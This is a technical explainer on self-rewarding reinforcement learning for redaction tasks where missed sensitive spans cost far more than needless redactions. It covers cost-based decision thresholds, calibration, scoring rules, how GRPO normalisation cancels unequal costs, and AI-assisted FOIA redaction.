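# Self-rewarding reinforcement learning when missed errors cost far more than false alarms

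## Self-grading models and tasks with unequal error costs

Self-rewarding reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores that the model gives to its own outputs. Much of the research uses mathematics problems, where one wrong answer is about as bad as another, but in many practical tasks some errors are much worse than others. For example, software that removes personal data from hospital letters can leave in a patient's name or black out the name of a town that identifies nobody, and the first error does far more harm. Self-grading is attractive for such tasks because people who can label the data are scarce and the data are often private. It is also risky, because a model may overlook the same things when grading that it overlooked when doing the task.

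### How the training works

Reinforcement learning scores what a system does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, a language model receives a prompt and produces several outputs, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A grader gives each rollout a score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, then repeats the process with the next prompt. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.

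An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) saves memory by doing without that network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Instead, it compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. To keep the steps small, GRPO limits how much any single update can change the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

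*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning model that made this recipe popular, describes a training run with 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million outputs, too many to grade by hand, so a program compared each final answer with a known correct one. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

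GRPO gets information about the task only through rewards. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, so it reinforces a wrong output that the grader approves as readily as a right one.

### Where a self-assigned score comes from

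Self-rewarding training replaces the answer key with the policy's own signals. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe three steps: sample rollouts from the current policy, estimate their rewards from those signals, and update the policy with an algorithm such as GRPO. Only the second step differs from training with an answer key. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), purely internal rewards are not anchored to a correct answer, an outcome in the world or a human evaluator.

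Developers get the score from four main sources.

- **A judging prompt.** The model reads its own output together with grading instructions and returns a mark; in the version that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced, it awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance and completeness and justifies the total in at most 100 words.
- **Agreement among rollouts.** The most common answer in the group stands in for the correct one, and every rollout that gives it earns the reward, a method that *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) traces to a system called TTRL.
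- **The model's confidence.** A system called Intuitor, for instance, gives higher rewards to outputs for which the model's next-word probabilities are far from an even spread.
- **Written principles.** Developers write down what a good output must do, and the model scores its outputs against that text.

The last of these overlaps with the first, since a principle has to reach the model through some kind of prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a related method at large scale. Its developers wrote rubrics for tasks that no simple program can check, and the network being trained also acted as the grader. They kept a small set of human annotations, so the grading was not entirely the model's own.

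He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that methods based on agreement or confidence assume an answer is more likely to be correct if the model gives it consistently or with high confidence. They add that voting suits tasks with a clear answer format, which many tasks lack. Removing personal data has such a format, since every piece of text is either kept or removed, so a developer could count votes on each piece. However, the assumption that consistent or confident answers are more likely to be correct might still be an obstacle.

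### Why developers want it

The usual argument for self-grading models is that labels are hard to get. He and colleagues argue that human supervision is too expensive to keep growing with the models, and that reliable answers become harder to obtain once a model matches the experts who would supply them. Tan and colleagues add that some organisations hold plenty of data with almost no labels, especially in private document collections. A hospital that wants a model to find patient identifiers in its letters would normally need people to mark the identifiers in thousands of letters first. It cannot easily send those letters to a labelling company, because they contain the information that the model is supposed to protect. A model that grades itself could train inside the hospital's own network.

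*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes a method for roughly this setting, in which a small model ranks its own candidate outputs using only local computation. It keeps one answer from a stronger model as a fixed example of good work, partly because purely self-generated signals tend to be unstable and to drift. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a similar tradeoff for AI feedback in general, which sharply cuts annotation costs but introduces biases, including a preference for the model's own outputs.

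*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much labelling a redaction task takes. Its test set has only 200 documents but needed 53,286 annotations, which the team made by hand with some help from language models. When 85 people then redacted a portion of the documents, they agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the items that the team considered sensitive in any setting, but on only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. Human labels are therefore uncertain too, particularly when sensitivity depends on context.

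### Redaction as the running case

Redaction means masking the sensitive parts of a text and leaving the rest unchanged. Brynjólfsson and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no decision on each character, unlike rewriting a text so that nobody can recognise the people in it. Organisations redact records before publishing them and, increasingly, redact text before passing it to a language model, because text given to a model or saved for later training can reappear in a model's output. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) lists typical inputs: a support ticket with a customer's name and phone number, a personnel file with a home address, and a résumé that also names the applicant's referees.

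A fixed list of words can't determine what to mask, because the same phone number is harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record. Telling the system to be strict doesn't solve the problem either, because strict redaction also removes harmless text. The benchmark *RedacBench* (2026) measures how many sensitive statements a redactor removes and how many harmless ones it preserves. Of the eleven models compared, GPT-5-mini, a small model using repeated rounds of redaction, removed the most sensitive statements (80.9%) but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

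The US Justice Department made both kinds of error when it published 3.5 million pages on the financier Jeffrey Epstein in early 2026. This example concerns redaction generally and does not assume that a language model did the work. According to KTVU's *Epstein files latest* (2026), the department withdrew thousands of documents and media files within days, after lawyers told a judge that faulty redactions had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties who had seen the originals complained that the department had also blacked out passages it should have left readable. In PBS's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials".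 Whether or not that figure is right, it measures how common the errors were and not the harm the victims complained about.

### Why accuracy ranks the models the wrong way round

A small example shows how counting errors differs from weighing them by cost. Suppose a document collection has 1,000 spans of text, 50 of them sensitive. A miss is a sensitive span the model leaves in place, and a false alarm is a harmless span it redacts. A miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, for a cost ratio of 100. Model A makes 1 miss and 20 false alarms, while Model B makes 5 misses and no false alarms. The table also includes two crude rules that need no model. The F1 column gives a standard score that combines the share of redactions that were correct with the share of sensitive spans found.

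| System | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 20 | 97.9% | 0.82 | 120 |
| Model B | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.95 | 500 |
| Redact everything | 0 | 950 | 5.0% | 0.10 | 950 |
| Redact nothing | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 5,000 |

Model B is more accurate than Model A but does more than four times as much damage. Flagging nothing does by far the most damage, even though it is 95% accurate because most text is harmless. F1 doesn't reward flagging nothing, but it still ranks B above A because it weights misses and false alarms equally. This is a problem because Brynjólfsson and colleagues report that F1 remains the dominant measure in the field. Their replacement, the R-Score, divides the number of sensitive items covered by the total number of sensitive items plus penalties for needless redactions. If each false alarm incurs a single penalty, A scores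 0.70 and B scores 0.90, which is still the wrong order for anyone who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

Those costs are a judgement, and the ranking depends on them. Model A has a lower total cost than B whenever a miss costs more than five times as much as a false alarm. Redacting everything has a lower total cost than A only when that ratio exceeds 930, so a high ratio alone doesn't justify it. The ratio also determines how sure a model should be that a span is harmless before leaving it unredacted.

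### Errors in the task and errors in the grading

Misses and false alarms are errors in the task. Self-rewarding training adds a second kind of error, because the grader can misjudge the output. Researchers identify grading errors by comparing the grader's reward with the oracle reward, the score that a grader with the correct answer would give. A grader over-rewards when it rewards a wrong output and under-rewards when it withholds the reward from a right one.

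Researchers at both levels use the same two technical terms, but with different meanings. In work on redaction, a false positive is typically a needless redaction. Gupta and Joshi, and Tan and colleagues, write about graders and use the term for a reward that the output did not deserve.

| Level | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the policy's decision about a span | False alarm: it redacts a harmless span | Miss: it leaves a sensitive span in place |
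| Grader: the reward for an output | Over-reward: it rewards a wrong output | Under-reward: it fails to reward a right output |

When a model leaves a patient's name in a letter and the grader gives the letter full marks, this serious error is a false negative for the task and a false positive for the grader. A claim that a method "reduces false positives" could therefore mean either fewer needless redactions or fewer rewarded leaks. Using "miss" and "false alarm" for the task, and "over-reward" and "under-reward" for the grader, avoids this ambiguity.

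Accuracy can also be misleading when applied to the grader. If a grader checks Model B's work span by span and approves everything, it agrees with the oracle on 995 of 1,000 spans (99.5%) but overlooks all five misses, which account for the entire cost of 500. An outside grader could fail in the same way, but there is a particular reason to expect this from a self-grading model. Whatever led the model to leave an unusual surname in place as a policy may also lead it to overlook that surname as a grader.

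During training, that grader scores 16 rollouts for each letter, some of which mask the surname while others leave it. If it scores both versions equally, training does nothing to correct the miss. If it penalizes the mask as needless damage to the text, rollouts that leave the name in place score higher than otherwise identical rollouts that remove it, and the update makes the leak more likely next time. The rewards look normal in both cases. An oracle reward would reveal the problem, but it requires the labels that the developer set out to do without.

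## Error costs, decision thresholds and calibration

A redaction model is rarely certain whether a span is sensitive. At best it has a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which redaction begins. The costs of the two errors determine the right threshold, but it only helps if the model's probabilities are accurate. When misses cost far more than false alarms, the threshold is close to zero, so the probabilities have to be accurate in a narrow range there.

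### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The standard rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors with unequal costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the rule as choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a span is sensitive with probability p. Leaving it in place is a mistake only if it is sensitive, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Redacting it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Redaction is the cheaper choice when

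p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

and solving for p gives

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by C_false alarm gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so the fraction depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost ratio | Redact when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

When missing a sensitive span is 100 times as bad as redacting a harmless one, a model should redact a span even if it is 98% sure that the span is harmless. Elkan compares this kind of decision to a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

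A threshold this low also makes redaction the default. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 spans were sensitive, so with no other evidence, a span has a 5% chance of being sensitive, which is five times the threshold. The model should therefore redact a span unless there is evidence that it is harmless, and that evidence must be at least 5.3 times as common among harmless spans as among sensitive ones.

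The costs can differ from span to span. Elkan notes that when a bank approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the amount of that payment. Similarly, missing a witness's home address might be treated as 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, and missing an office phone number as 10 times as costly, which gives thresholds of 0.1% and 9.1%.

Developers can also build the costs into the training data. Elkan proves a formula under which moving a standard classifier's threshold from 50% to 0.99% requires keeping only one in every 100 harmless examples, or keeping them all at a hundredth of the weight. However, Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, the two families of methods the paper examines. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities. Language models learn differently,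 so the argument about rebalancing may not apply to them. Following the recommendation would still let developers change the cost ratio later without retraining the model.

### Capping the miss rate instead

Sometimes nobody can say what a miss costs. The Neyman-Pearson approach doesn't require that figure. It sets a maximum for the miss rate, the share of sensitive items that the system misses, and then makes false alarms as rare as possible within that limit.

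Both approaches redact spans in order from most to least likely to be sensitive, but they stop at different points. Suppose a model with accurate probabilities divides the 1,000 spans into four groups.

| Probability of being sensitive | Spans | Expected sensitive | Expected harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 39.2 |
| About 0.02% | 890 | 0.2 | 889.8 |

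Suppose the hospital caps the miss rate at 5%, or 2.5 of the 50 sensitive spans, and treats spans with the same probability alike. Redacting only the top group leaves 3 expected misses, which is too many. Redacting the 10% group as well leaves 1 expected miss and causes 21 false alarms, so the software stops there. The cost rule with a ratio of 100 redacts one more group, which leaves 0.2 expected misses and causes 60.2 false alarms. At that ratio, the total expected cost is 80.2 under the cost rule and 121 under the cap.

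A cap therefore implies a cost ratio even if nobody chose one. Redacting spans at 10% but leaving spans at 2% makes sense only if a miss costs between 9 and 49 times as much as a false alarm. A hospital that believed the ratio was 100 would contradict itself by adopting the 5% cap.

The cap suits cases where a law or contract fixes the acceptable miss rate, or where the parties can't agree on what cost to assign to a leak. But it doesn't account for scale. A 2% miss rate means one exposed item in a collection with 50 sensitive spans and 1,000 in a collection with 50,000. The cap also doesn't limit how much harmless text the system may destroy to stay under it. The cost rule accounts for scale, destroyed text and costs that differ between items, but it needs cost estimates that people may dispute. Checking a cap requires an estimate of the real miss rate, so people have to look for what the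 model missed.

### Why errors near the threshold matter most

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 3% of the spans it rates at 3% turn out to be sensitive. The cost rule assumes good calibration, and at a cost ratio of 100, a small calibration error can reverse a decision.

If a span's true probability of being sensitive is 3% but the model rates it at 0.5%, the rating is below the threshold and the software leaves the span in place, at an expected cost of 0.03 × 100 = 3.0. Redacting it would have had an expected cost of 0.97, so an error of 2.5 percentage points has tripled the expected cost. If the model rates a span at 60% when the true probability is 90%, the error is twelve times as large but has no effect, because the software redacts the span either way.

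Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, gives the harmful error less weight than the harmless one. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If 40 of 1,000 spans have a stated probability of 0.5% when the actual frequency is 3%, which is the harmful error, they add at most 0.001 to the measure, while 40 spans with the harmless error, a stated 60% when the actual frequency is 90%, can add 0.012.

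Binning can hide the harmful error completely. Suppose the model also rates 40 other spans at 3% when their true probability is 0.5%. With ten bins of equal width, all 80 spans fall into the lowest bin, where the average rating and the average true probability are both 1.75%, so the measured error is zero. Yet the software leaves the riskier 40 spans in place and redacts the safer 40, which adds about 101 to the expected cost, about 81 of it from the spans it should have redacted.

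With labelled data, a developer could repair some of this by changing the threshold. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, gives probabilities that are too extreme but tends to rank examples correctly, and recommends finding a threshold by experiment. Changing the threshold doesn't help when the ranking is wrong, as with the two groups of 40 spans.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

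A better option might be to train the model to state accurate probabilities in the first place, using a proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores a stated probability against the outcome, and stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 if the span is sensitive, 0 if not). If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

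A proper scoring rule can still be insensitive to the errors that matter most. Under the Brier score, the extra expected penalty for stating q instead of the true probability p is (q − p)². Rating a 3% span at 0.5% adds a penalty of 0.000625, while rating a 90% span at 60% adds 0.09, or 144 times as much. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive near zero. It still penalises the harmless error on the 90% span about eight times as heavily as the harmful error on the 3% span.

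Developers can build a scoring rule with a different emphasis by changing how much weight each decision threshold gets. At each threshold t, a decision-maker redacts when the stated probability q exceeds t, and the penalty is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. These penalties make t the right threshold, so stating the true probability always minimises the expected penalty. This remains true after averaging the penalties over many thresholds, whatever the weights. Equal weights from 0 to 1 produce half the Brier score, and weights of 1 / (t(1 − t)) produce the logarithmic score.

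For redaction, a developer could put all the weight on thresholds between 0.2% and 5%, which correspond to cost ratios between about 500 and 20. Rating a 3% span at 0.5% would then incur an extra penalty, but rating a 90% span at 60% would not. The model would therefore have no incentive to distinguish 60% from 90%, so a developer who wants meaningful probabilities outside that range should put some weight there too. If all the weight were on a single threshold, the score would depend only on which side of it a rating fell, and the ratings might be useless if the cost ratio later changed.

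### Training models to state their confidence

Researchers have tried several ways of training language models to state their confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from a flaw in ordinary training with an answer key, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR, has the model state its confidence after answering and subtracts the Brier score from the reward:

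reward = correct − (confidence − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0.

A model cannot increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, even though this makes the Brier penalty zero. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A certainly wrong answer therefore earns 0, while an answer with even odds earns 0.25. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the answer with even odds would earn about −0.19, which is less than the deliberately wrong answer would earn. Damani and colleagues prove that combining a correctness reward with a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem, provided the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the score. A redaction model that only rates spans chosen by other software would not have this problem, since it couldn't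 swap a hard question for an easy one.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The team removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Ordinary training reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for RLCR. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is often still high in absolute terms.

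Those are large improvements, but they don't establish that RLCR could support a 1% threshold. The confidence in these experiments is the model's probability that its own answer is right, so the redaction threshold corresponds to being 99% sure that a span is harmless. The reported calibration error is an average over ten bins, and the main results don't include a separate figure for confidence near 99%. Even the best average, 0.03, is three percentage points, about three times the threshold. RLCR also needs correct answers during training, so it isn't a self-rewarding method.

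In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google aim instead to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence. They estimate internal confidence from how consistently the model answers when sampled repeatedly. They call this match between stated and internal confidence faithful calibration, and distinguish it from matching confidence to accuracy.

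In RLMF, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and predicts how well its scores will match the agreement among samples. The training code measures the actual match, called faithfulness. If a response has above-average faithfulness, the code multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by up to two, with the largest increase when the model predicted the match accurately. Training used 2,000 trivia questions, and testing used ten datasets. On a faithfulness scale where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with RLMF, but scored 0.51 after the same training without the self-prediction step. GPT-5, which received special prompting but not this training, scored 0.61.

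A redaction model can report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. If it overlooks an unusual surname in every sample, its answers agree perfectly, and a faithful report of its confidence is that the surname is certainly harmless. Agreement among samples is also a coarse measure. With 16 rollouts, the smallest disagreement that can appear is one in 16, or 6.25%, and a model that flags a span 3% of the time will flag it in none of the 16 rollouts about 61% of the time. The main results in Liu and colleagues use bins ten percentage points wide, so they can't show whether the method separates 99.5% from 97%. RLMF also depends on outside answers, because its reward includes terms for correctness and for calibration against accuracy.

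Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) does dispense with them. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) use a frozen copy of the model to generate ten candidate solutions per question. They measure confidence as the difference in probability between the most probable next word and the second most probable, averaged over the words of the answer. They then train a reward model to prefer the more confident solutions, and train the original model against it.

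RLSF had a small and inconsistent effect on calibration. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the calibration error fell from 20.8% to 18.4% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 42.9% to 41.9% on another. For the smaller Gemma 2, it rose slightly on both, from 7.4% to 7.8% and from 12.2% to 12.5%. These results are for the PPO version. The abstract says that RLSF restores "well-behaved calibration", which seems too strong for these numbers. It is also hard to see why the method would fix the low end of the scale, since a ranking by confidence doesn't show whether a 99% rating should have been 97%. As with the other two methods, the reported results include no test near the 1% threshold.

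*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the penalty in the prompt. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeds t, which is another form of Elkan's rule. For redaction, the prompt could set a penalty of 100 points for leaving a sensitive span in place and a reward of 1 point for correctly leaving a harmless one. A hospital and a public archive could then use the same model with different penalties. However, the paper's suggested values of t run only from 50% to 90%, for a maximum penalty of 9 points. A penalty of 100 puts t at about 99%, and a model can follow that instruction well only if it can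 already tell a 97% chance of being right from a 99.5% chance.

### Who decides what a miss costs

All of this takes the cost ratio as given, but in practice people disagree about it, partly because the two errors harm different people. When a letter is published, a missed name harms the patient, while a false alarm harms whoever wanted to read the letter.

The US government's plans to use AI in handling requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) have made this conflict public. The act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold material covered by exemptions such as personal privacy. *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (24matins, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that US Customs and Border Protection was to use Google tools that suggest redactions, with staff making the final decisions. Its parent agency, the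 Department of Homeland Security (DHS), planned to use such tools on more than 10% of its requests by the end of September, or roughly 100,000 to 140,000 records.

The Department of Homeland Security ended fiscal 2025 with 245,572 pending FOIA requests, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. The article also quotes the department's official inventory of AI uses, which describes a tool to "streamline the identification and redaction of sensitive content" and classifies it as not high-impact. That classification exempts the tool from some risk-management requirements.

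Critics mostly worried about false alarms. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that agencies already redact too much, that AI trained on their past responses will reflect this, and that automation "almost guarantees" over-redaction. In *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, Yildirim (2026) quotes a FOIA expert at the University of Florida who warned of "a very powerful tool for secrecy". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026), the lawyer Adam Marshall argues that FOIA is meant to release as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. Marshall also wants the White House budget office to presume FOIA processing is a high-impact use of AI.

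Kunkler's point about past responses matters when choosing a ratio. A ratio estimated by working backwards from what experienced reviewers redacted, as with the hospital's 5% cap, may be much higher than the public would accept. An agency suffers little when it withholds too much, and sometimes it benefits because the passage would have embarrassed it. A model trained on its past decisions would learn the same ratio without anyone having defended it.

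The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published more about its own system. Robles (2026) reported in November, in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*, that the system was still in testing. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI) describes a run that applied 148,813 redactions to 13,089 pages in about eight hours. In the pages that people checked, the system had missed no name, personal address or identifying number. The overview doesn't give the number of pages checked or the number of needless redactions.

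It also gives a single error rate for the pilot, below 5%, without separating misses from false alarms. Models A and B from the earlier example would both meet that standard, although B does far more damage. HHS could probably count the two kinds of error separately with data it already has. In a privacy assessment of the redaction software, HHS (2026) states that reviewers edit and finalise the suggested redactions and that the system logs both the suggestions and the edits. Comparing these logs would show how many redactions reviewers added and how many they removed, but not the errors they overlooked.

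Some disputes about the cost ratio come from accounting errors. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, a mistake that is easy to make in redaction. If an agency counts each leak as a loss of 100 and each prevented leak as a gain of 100, it counts the same harm twice, which doubles the effective ratio to 200 and halves the threshold to 0.5%.

Other disagreements are about values, which no formula can settle, but they may affect fewer spans than the argument suggests. If one side favors a ratio of 20 and the other a ratio of 500, both would redact every span rated above 4.8% and leave every span rated below 0.2%. In the collection of 1,000 spans divided into four groups, they would disagree only about the 40 spans rated 2%, which are few enough to review by hand. Spans that the model wrongly rates below 0.2% are more dangerous, because both sides would leave them in place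 and no reviewer would see them.

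## Putting unequal costs into the reward

A decision threshold governs what software does with a finished model's probabilities. A developer could instead build the costs into training, so that the model itself learns when to redact. The simplest way is to charge each rollout for its errors:

reward = −(C_miss × misses) − (C_false alarm × false alarms).

At a cost ratio of 100, a letter with one miss scores −100, a letter with three false alarms scores −3, and a perfect letter scores 0. A model that maximised the average reward would minimise the expected cost, so it would follow the threshold formula. However, GRPO normalises the rewards before using them, which removes much of the information about costs. This happens even with a perfect grader, which the rest of this section assumes.

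### How group normalisation cancels the costs

Researchers call the normalised version of a reward r its advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive number a and then adds a constant b. Each reward's distance from the group mean is multiplied by a, while b drops out because it shifts the rewards and their mean equally. The standard deviation is also multiplied by a, so the advantage, which is the distance divided by the standard deviation, doesn't change. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, adds that Adam, a common algorithm for applying updates, also cancels any rescaling of the whole gradient.

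For example, suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, seven are clean and get a reward of 0, and one has a miss and gets −C. The group mean is −C/8, so the miss is 7C/8 below the mean, and the standard deviation is √7 × C/8. Dividing the miss's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether C is 1 or 100. A false alarm gets the same advantage if it is the group's only error.

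The cost ratio therefore matters only in groups that contain both kinds of error. The table shows the advantages in a group with six clean rollouts, one false alarm and one miss.

| Cost ratio | Clean rollout | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.44 | 0 | −2.62 |
| 100 | +0.38 | +0.35 | −2.65 |
| 1,000 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

At a ratio of 100, the miss lowers the group mean to −12.6, so the false alarm's reward of −1 is well above average. The update then pushes towards the false alarm almost as strongly as towards a clean rollout, which encourages over-flagging. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that when several rewards share one denominator, the one with the largest scale dominates. This effect fades once the model stops missing errors, because a false alarm among clean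 rollouts again gets an advantage of −2.65.

Mixed groups are probably common for long letters with many spans, but they can't occur when each prompt contains a single span. That span is either sensitive or harmless, so every error in its group is of the same kind. If a share p of the spans that look alike to the model are sensitive, the push towards redacting them is proportional to p and the push against it is proportional to 1 − p. The model therefore learns to redact when p exceeds 50%, although at a cost ratio of 100 it should redact when p exceeds 0.99%.

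### Dropping the standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by response length that had favoured long wrong answers. They dropped the standard deviation to address question difficulty rather than unequal costs, because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong, such as the 7–1 split that *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses as an example. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so dividing by it changes which questions the model learns most from.

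Dropping the division also lets the advantages reflect the unequal costs again. With a cost ratio of 100, a single miss among seven clean rollouts now has an advantage of −87.5, and a single false alarm has −0.875. For single-span prompts, training favours redaction when p × 100 exceeds 1 − p, which matches the threshold formula. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising system whose developers dropped the division for this reason. Their model decides whether to show an advertisement, and they penalise unwanted advertisements more than missed opportunities.

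The disadvantage is noisier training, because individual updates can go in the wrong direction. In the mixed group, the false alarm's advantage is now +11.6, so the update still makes false alarms more likely. These errors average out over many groups because subtracting the group mean doesn't change the expected direction of the update.

Rare misses make the noise worse. Suppose each training step uses 256 rollouts, as in Hou's experiments, and one rollout in 1,000 contains a miss. About 77% of steps then contain no miss and can only discourage false alarms. When a miss does appear, its advantage is about 100 times as large as that of a lone false alarm. If the training software limits the size of each update, it may cancel part of the larger penalty for misses that the developer wanted to restore. Standard GRPO can be unstable too, because dividing by a very small standard deviation can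 produce unstable gradients (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Experiments on dropping the division have had mixed results, and most didn't involve unequal costs:

- The Dr. GRPO team used rewards of 1 and 0 on mathematics problems, and found that their changes shortened wrong answers while maintaining accuracy.
- Hou trained a model with one billion parameters on school mathematics. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a gap no larger than the usual variation between runs.
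- In the work on faithful confidence described earlier, Liu and colleagues at Yale and Google found that dropping the division improved their faithfulness score by 0.06 on average.
- Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, none of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3% under standard GRPO.

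The last team, at NVIDIA, recommends normalising each reward separately and then adding them, a method called GDPO. For redaction, the training code would normalise the miss counts and the false-alarm counts, then multiply the miss part by 100. A lone miss would have an advantage of −265 and a lone false alarm −2.65. GDPO then rescales the whole batch, which keeps the advantages to a manageable size and preserves the ratio between them. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised correct formatting to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

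Separate normalisation also keeps information that a single total loses. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising makes different trade-offs indistinguishable. For example, at a cost ratio of 100, a letter with one miss gets the same reward as a letter with 100 false alarms. A developer who trusts the cost ratio would want the two letters to score the same, but one who is unsure of it may prefer to keep the two counts separate.

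### Flagging everything or nothing

Lopsided penalties can lead a model to treat all spans alike. In the earlier collection of 1,000 spans, the total penalty is 950 for redacting everything and 5,000 for redacting nothing, so a model that can't yet distinguish sensitive spans from harmless ones does best by redacting everything. It may then get stuck, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which all eight rollouts redact everything.

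When normalisation cancels the costs, the model can fail in the opposite way. Only 5% of the spans in that collection are sensitive, far below the 50% threshold that GRPO effectively applies to single-span prompts, so a model that can't tell sensitive spans from the rest would learn to leave every span in place.

Training on one example can also change the model's answers to others. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses this effect in a model that judges whether programs are buggy, trained with GRPO, which subtracts the group mean from each reward. The answer "buggy" can become more likely even for programs outside the training batch, depending on the reward for that answer on each class of program and on how strongly an update on one class affects the other. A large reward for catching sensitive names might similarly teach a redactor to flag names in general.

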